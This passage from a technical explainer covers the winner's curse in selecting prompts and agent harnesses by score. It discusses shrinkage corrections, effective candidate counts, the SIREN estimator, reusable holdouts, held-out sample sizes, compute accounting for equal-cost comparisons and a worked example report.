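Choosing by raw score keeps regret low because it uses all the data. For two prompts whose true accuracies differ by 3 points, each tested on 100 questions, the formula in *Valuing Winners* gives an expected regret of 0.97 points. Choosing on only half the questions raises it to 1.12.

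Berman and colleagues also simulated tests like those on Optimizely, a platform for comparing versions of websites. The tests had two to ten versions, and 82% of the versions had no real effect. With few versions, cross-fitting had the least bias and shrinkage had the lowest squared error. The bootstrap redraws the data at random many times, repeats the selection each time and measures the average overstatement. It became more competitive as the number of versions grew.

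A correction can change a decision when switching is worthwhile only above a minimum gain. Suppose that the current prompt is as good as the average candidate and that the minimum gain is 4 points. The raw lead of 9.7 points would justify switching, but the corrected lead of 2.9 would not. However, many corrections make the estimate more variable. Berman and colleagues warn that a company testing a new version against a well-tuned one may then be unable to show that a real improvement exists.

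### How many candidates the search really had

Some corrections do depend on the number of candidates, N. A common one subtracts from the winner's score the noise in a score times √(2 ln N), the upper bound given in the first section. It assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, which is rarely true of prompts that are variations on one instruction.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measured the inflation in a winner's score. It recorded which questions two small language models answered correctly with each of 105 to 111 prompts on three text-classification tasks. It then simulated searches with up to 100 prompts and 20 to 200 questions. On one task, inflation reached 8.8 points with 100 prompts and 100 questions.

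The preprint converts each pool into an effective number of independent candidates. One estimate uses the participation ratio, a standard measure of how many independent directions a set of data has. In its usual form it is

effective number = N² / (sum of r² over all pairs)

where r is the correlation between two prompts' results, and the sum counts every ordered pair and each prompt with itself. The result is N if the prompts are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With 108 prompts and a correlation of 0.7 between every two, it is about 2. The other estimate works backwards from the measured inflation. Both put the pools at roughly 1.5 to 3.5 independent candidates.

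The correction depends heavily on which candidate count the formula uses. With 4.6 points of noise in each score, the formula subtracts 14.0 points for 108 candidates, 7.3 for 3.5 and 4.1 for 1.5. In the preprint's tests, correcting with the raw count was worse than not correcting at all. Using the effective number instead gave less bias, smaller errors and better intervals, and no other method had a lower mean squared error.

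Prompts written by a language model were the least diverse. Their effective number was 2 to 4% of the raw count, compared with 14 to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases. Asking a model for another hundred prompts may therefore add far fewer than a hundred effective prompts to a search.

The effective number is probably best read as a setting that makes this correction work, not as a literal count of different prompts. With 100 right-or-wrong questions, the noise in a score is at most 5 points, so the best of four independent prompts would be inflated by about 5 points at most, well short of the measured 8.8. The mismatch probably arises because the preprint also uses √(2 ln N) to calculate the effective number from the measured inflation. That bound is much too high for small N, so a small number can fit a large inflation.

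The shrinkage rule requires a good estimate of the candidate-specific noise, but not a count of the candidates. If 108 prompts are nearly identical, they get nearly identical scores on the same questions, so the winner's lead is already small.

### Errors that remain after correction

A few very poor candidates can make the scores look more reliable than they are for comparing the rest. Suppose that fourteen of the sixteen prompts have a true accuracy of 70%, and two break the required answer format and reach only 40%. These two widen the spread of scores, raising the estimated reliability to about 83%. The best of the fourteen will score about 78% by luck, and the rule will lower that score only to about 76%, still well above the true 70%. The estimated reliability is high because the broken prompts score far below the working ones, so it doesn't show how well the test separates the working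 prompts from each other.

Hu and Tang's rewrites included such failures. Using the actual distribution of effects instead of a normal curve reduced the average error in predicting what share of the lead was real, from 0.064 to 0.034. That distribution came from scoring every rewrite on hundreds of held-out questions, which a developer who needs a correction usually hasn't done.

Shrinking towards the candidates' average also leaves any error that all the candidates share. In a keep-if-better loop, every rewrite competes with the same current instruction. If that instruction was unlucky on the selection questions, all the rewrites appear to improve on it. Hu and Tang therefore treat the two parts of a measured gain separately:

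estimated gain = μ + R × (winner's gain − average gain) + R_c × (average gain − μ)

Here μ is the typical true effect of a rewrite, R is the reliability of differences between rewrites, and R_c = q²/(q² + e² + N × c²), where c² is the variance of the shared noise. In their runs, about half of the noise was shared.

Suppose a loop tries four rewrites on 16 selection questions. They appear to gain 10 points on average, and the best appears to gain 18. If the true effects have a spread of 3 points and each kind of noise has a variance of 62.5 squared points, R is 0.13 and R_c is 0.03. The best rewrite's estimated gain is then 1.3 points if rewrites neither help nor harm on average (μ = 0), but −3.6 points if they typically lower accuracy by 5 points. Whether to adopt it therefore depends on μ, which has to come from earlier experience or a pilot run.

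Shrinkage removed most of the average overstatement in Hu and Tang's whole runs, but the average error in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. They attribute this to the shared error.

The model also assumes that each score is a fresh measurement, which is not true when the selection set is reused. GEPA, for example, has already used the validation questions to select the candidates in its pool. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the model predicted. For MIPROv2 with 16 questions on TREC, the model instead predicted too large an overstatement, 9.0 points when the observed value was 5.5.

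Missing candidates cause a similar error. If the developer of the sixteen prompts records only the top four, those four scores will average about 76.6% and differ by less than the noise. The estimated reliability is then zero, and the rule corrects the winner's score to 76.6% instead of 72.9%.

Scorer bias is the hardest problem, because no calculation on the same scores can separate it from quality. In the earlier example with a biased judge, the shrinkage rule does no better than rescoring with the same judge. It leaves a lead of 5.1 points, of which only 2.5 are real. An unbiased judge could give exactly the same scores to prompts that differed more in quality, and then all 5.1 points would be real.

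*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) reports a similar problem in research on decision-making. Many studies train a model to predict what would happen under each option, use it to choose, and then use predictions again to estimate the benefit. Of 55 papers in this area from the journal *Management Science*, 53 estimated the benefit this way. Most corrections for the winner's curse assume that the predictions are right on average. Bastani and colleagues prove that if they are not, the reported benefit can be inflated by any amount, even when one model makes the choices and a second model, trained on separate data, evaluates them.

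They also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities to help them find work, and set it up so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard evaluation still showed a gain in employment of about 60%, and repeating it on resampled data gave similar results. Published estimates for real programmes range from 22% to 75%. Those gains may be partly or wholly real, but the predictions cannot establish that. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique, one of the teams that had published an estimate measured the benefit again without using predicted outcomes.

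## Designing a report of a search gain

To get a more reliable figure than these calculations can give, a developer has to collect new data. The kind of data needed depends on what the report claims.

| Quantity | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Quality of the chosen candidate | The winner's scores on new items, preferably from a second scorer as well |
| Expected performance of the whole search | Several complete searches with new selection items and seeds, and each winner's scores on new items |
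| Advantage at equal compute | The winner's and a simpler method's scores on the same new items, and a full count of what each cost |

As with training runs, a company deploying one candidate needs to know that candidate's quality, while a paper proposing a search method should report the search's expected performance. Anyone deciding whether to search at all needs to know the advantage of searching at equal compute.

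A single search gives a poor estimate of how well the search performs on average. In the sixteen-prompt example, the winner's true accuracy averages about 73% over many repetitions, but the winner of any one search typically differs from that average by 2.7 points. Even with one winner's accuracy measured perfectly, the search's expected performance would be uncertain by about 5 points either way. Running ten complete searches would reduce this uncertainty to just under 2 points.

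### SIREN

Ten searches cost ten times as much as one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a cheaper procedure called SIREN, which begins after a single search has finished:

1. Freeze the shortlist of candidates that the search kept.
2. Take questions that the search never used and split them at random into a choosing half and a scoring half.
3. Score every candidate on the choosing half and give higher-scoring candidates more weight.
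4. Average the candidates' scores on the scoring half, using those weights.
5. Repeat with new random splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.

To compute the confidence interval, a program works out how much each question moved the final figure, either directly through the scores in step 4 or indirectly by changing the weights in step 3. It multiplies each question's contribution by a random draw from a normal distribution, adds up the results and repeats this 2,000 times. The spread of the totals gives the interval. This form of bootstrap requires no new model answers and no second search.

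The intervals are valid if the shortlist stays fixed and there are many questions, drawn independently from the kind of task the system will face. The weights must also change smoothly with the scores, which rules out always picking the top scorer. In a simulation with two candidates of similar quality, nominal 95% intervals covered the right value as little as 89.8% of the time when the program always picked the top scorer. With smooth weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

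Smooth weights can pull the reported accuracy away from the winner's and toward the average. SIREN makes each weight proportional to exp(score/τ), and the main experiments set τ to 1, with scores between 0 and 1. Two candidates that score 80% and 70% then get nearly equal weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. Applied to the sixteen prompts, SIREN with this setting would report about 70.1%, almost exactly the average prompt's accuracy, although the developer plans to deploy a winner with an accuracy of about 73%. A smaller τ follows the winner more closely but brings back the problem with the intervals.

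Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, using eleven open models, two search methods and four search budgets. The winner's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's average stayed within 0.2 points of it. But the reference used SIREN's own nearly equal weights, so much of the gap is the real difference between the best candidate and an ordinary one. Compared with the quantity each was meant to estimate, the winner's score was off by an average of 0.22 points and SIREN by 0.24. Both comparisons treated the questions already scored as the whole population, so they are weak evidence about new questions.

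In the simulations with 500 questions, all candidates were equally good, but the winner's score was 1.5 points too high with 3 candidates and 4.0 points too high with 50. The search over 50 candidates therefore beat the search over 3 in 94% of trials, despite having no better candidate to select. SIREN's average error was under half a point.

Two smaller experiments used new law questions and complete searches, both with the model Qwen3-8B. One used nested cross-validation, which holds out a fifth of the questions, runs the whole search on the rest, scores the winner on the held-out fifth and repeats until every question has been held out once. Over 20 searches, SIREN's estimates averaged 0.66 points higher than the scores of its own weighting rule on the held-out questions. In the other experiment, SIREN's rule after one search scored 0.47 points below the average score of the winners of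 ten searches, with a 95% interval from 3.0 points below to 1.9 above. This interval is too wide to establish agreement within one point, the margin set in advance.

SIREN estimates the value of one shortlist under one weighting rule, and that value may differ from the search's expected performance. A developer who will deploy a single winner would do better to score that winner on a held-out set.

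### How many held-out questions

If v is again the variance of the difference between the two prompts' results on one question, the number of questions needed for a 95% margin of error m is

n = 1.96² × v / m²

With right-or-wrong answers, v is roughly the share of questions that only one of the two prompts gets right. If that share is 15%, a margin of 3 points requires about 640 questions.

| Variance per question | 5-point margin | 3-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
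|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15, same questions for both prompts | 230 | 640 | 1,440 | 5,760 |
| 0.20, same questions for both prompts | 310 | 850 | 1,920 | 7,680 |
| 0.42, separate questions for each prompt | 650 | 1,790 | 4,030 | 16,130 |

The last row assumes an accuracy of about 70% and gives the number of questions the developer would need for each prompt. The easiest improvement is to give both prompts the same questions. By the same formula, the 64-question audit described earlier has a margin of about 10 points.

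An experiment with a 3-point margin will miss a true gain of exactly 3 points half the time, because the measured gain will fall below the margin. Detecting that gain in 80% of experiments would take about 1,310 questions at a variance of 0.15.

### Why a held-out set wears out

A held-out score is unbiased only while nobody has used the held-out questions to make a choice. Suppose that 100 programs answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions by guessing. The best of them will score about 54% by luck. A developer who sees all 100 scores can get a higher score by reversing the answers of every program that scored below 50% and taking a majority vote. The vote will score about 60% on these questions and 50% on any others. With 500 programs, it would score about 71% on these questions.

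An agent does a milder version of this, even if nobody intends it, when it reads its score after each attempt and keeps whatever raised the score.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that the problem is easy to handle if the developer fixes the list of candidates before seeing any held-out result. By a standard bound, about 1,660 questions are then enough to keep all of 100 scores within 5 points of their true values, with 95% confidence. The problem is harder when earlier scores influence later candidates.

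Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the developer and the held-out set. The developer can use a separate working set freely. For each candidate, the program, called Thresholdout, does the following:

1. It compares the candidate's average score on the working set with its average on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 1 point plus some random noise, it returns the working-set score. The developer learns only that the two agree.
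3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The number of candidates the program can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them overfit the working set. Prompt search on small samples is unlikely to meet that condition. The winner among the sixteen prompts scores about 7 points too high on the questions used to select it, so nearly every winner of such a search would use up part of the program's budget for overfitting.

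*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives a simpler rule for competition leaderboards. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, so small lucky improvements reveal almost nothing about the hidden answers. With k submissions and n questions, the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of k, while the Ladder's error grows only as the cube root of log(kn)/n. The rule gives no score for submissions that don't improve enough, which is acceptable for a leaderboard but awkward for a researcher who wants to know how every candidate did.

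The Ladder also assumes that each participant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A team of agents that share their scores would cause the same problem if each agent had separate access.

Neither guarantee helps much with a benchmark of a few hundred questions. For 100 candidates, an error of at most 5 points and 95% confidence, the Ladder's theorem requires about 280,000 questions, and the simpler bound for Thresholdout requires about 5.5 million, even with the smallest possible budget. These are worst-case figures, and real competitions can produce much less overfitting. When Blum and Hardt replayed the submissions from a contest on the platform Kaggle, they found little overfitting, and the Ladder's ranking was very close to the ordinary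 one.

For most developers, the practical choice is to set aside a final test set, score the winner and the baseline on it once, and state in the report that it was used only this once. If the search resumes after a disappointing result, the old set becomes another selection set, and the next report needs a new test set. None of these methods removes scorer bias.

### Counting the compute

An equal-compute comparison needs a record of everything that went into the winner:

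- model answers, including those from rejected candidates
- scorer calls, and the time or tokens they took
- runs that crashed, or that the developer abandoned because the results looked poor
- trial runs used to tune the search method or the baseline

Abandoned runs matter twice, because they cost compute and add candidates to the search. The search and the baseline also need equal tuning.

Counting only attempts can leave out a noticeable share of the work. In the Terminal-Bench experiment by Wang and colleagues, each attempt at a task could take up to 300 model turns. The agent that summarised attempts could take up to 25 turns per task, and the agent that rewrote the harness could take up to 500 per round. At these limits, a round of 89 tasks would take 26,700 turns for the attempts and another 2,725 for the summaries and rewriting, about a tenth more.

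A developer who has logged many independent runs can also report what a smaller budget would have achieved, as Oved and colleagues recommend. Sort the final scores of n runs from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. The expected best score from k of those runs is

expected best of k = Σ x_i × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b exceeds a. Repeating the calculation with each run cut off at earlier steps gives the expected result for every combination of number and length of runs, without any new computation. On a task about scheduling language-model requests, the method EvoX did as well with 32 runs of 60 steps as it did with any larger budget. That is about a quarter of the full 40 runs of 200 steps, so reporting only the full budget would have made the method look four times as expensive as it needed to be.

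### Spreading the cost over later use

Defenders of search can fairly object that an equal-compute comparison charges the whole search to the test tasks. Repeated sampling leaves nothing behind, while a search may produce a prompt or harness that works for years. The cost should then be spread over all the tasks it will serve:

break-even tasks = search cost / (attempts per task without the search − attempts per task with its result)

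The harness search on Terminal-Bench made five rounds of 89 attempts, or 445 in total. If one attempt with the evolved harness does as well as five with the original, the harness saves four attempts per task and makes up for the search after about 111 tasks. Adding a tenth to the search total for summaries and rewriting raises this to about 122. If one attempt with the evolved harness is only as good as two with the original, it takes 445 tasks, even without the added tenth. A change of model may make the harness obsolete before it has saved as many attempts as the search used.

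Whether later use justifies the search depends on how well the harness does on new tasks. In the test by Wang and colleagues on unseen tasks, the evolved harness was on average no better than the original, so on that estimate no amount of later use would justify the search. The harnesses in *Evo-Bench* improved results on unseen tasks, which makes the argument from later use stronger, although nobody has compared them with five attempts per task.

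### A model report

Suppose the developer of the sixteen prompts sees a winning score of 80% and an average of 70%, then tests the winning prompt and the original prompt on 640 new questions. With the winning prompt, the model answers each question once and gets 470 right. With the original prompt, which nobody chose for its score, the model answers each question three times, and its first answers are right on 450 questions. The two prompts differ on 96 questions, so v is about 0.15. Two people who don't know which prompt produced which answer also mark the answers to 200 of the questions without the answer key.

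The developer expects to use the prompt for 800 questions before the next revision. The search scored 1,600 answers, which amounts to two extra answers for each of those questions. A fair baseline is therefore a majority vote over three answers from the original prompt, and the vote gets 461 of the 640 questions right. With these invented results, the report would read:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
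| Candidates | 16 prompts from one search, no abandoned runs |
| Selection score | 80% on 100 questions (average of all 16 prompts: 70%) |
| Held-out score | 73.4% ± 3.4 points on 640 new questions, used once |
| Held-out gain over the original prompt | 3.1 ± 3.0 points |
| Gain according to human markers | 2.5 ± 5.4 points on 200 questions |
| Shrunken estimate of accuracy | 73%, with a 95% interval of 68–78% |
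| Cost of the search | 1,600 scored answers, plus writing the prompts |
| Cost of the held-out check | 2,560 answers, plus the human marking |
| Gain over a majority vote at equal compute | 1.4 ± 3.0 points |
| Expected performance of a repeated search | Not estimated |

The shrunken estimate and the held-out score come from different questions, so the developer can combine them, weighting each by its precision. The combined estimate is 73.3%, with a margin of about 2.8 points. The human markers found a similar gain, but 200 questions are too few to rule out a substantial bias in the answer key.

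The new prompt is probably better than the original, but the report does not show that the search was worthwhile for 800 questions. At 8,000 questions, the search would add the equivalent of only a fifth of an answer per question, so the fair baseline would be a single answer from the original prompt, and the relevant gain would be 3.1 points.
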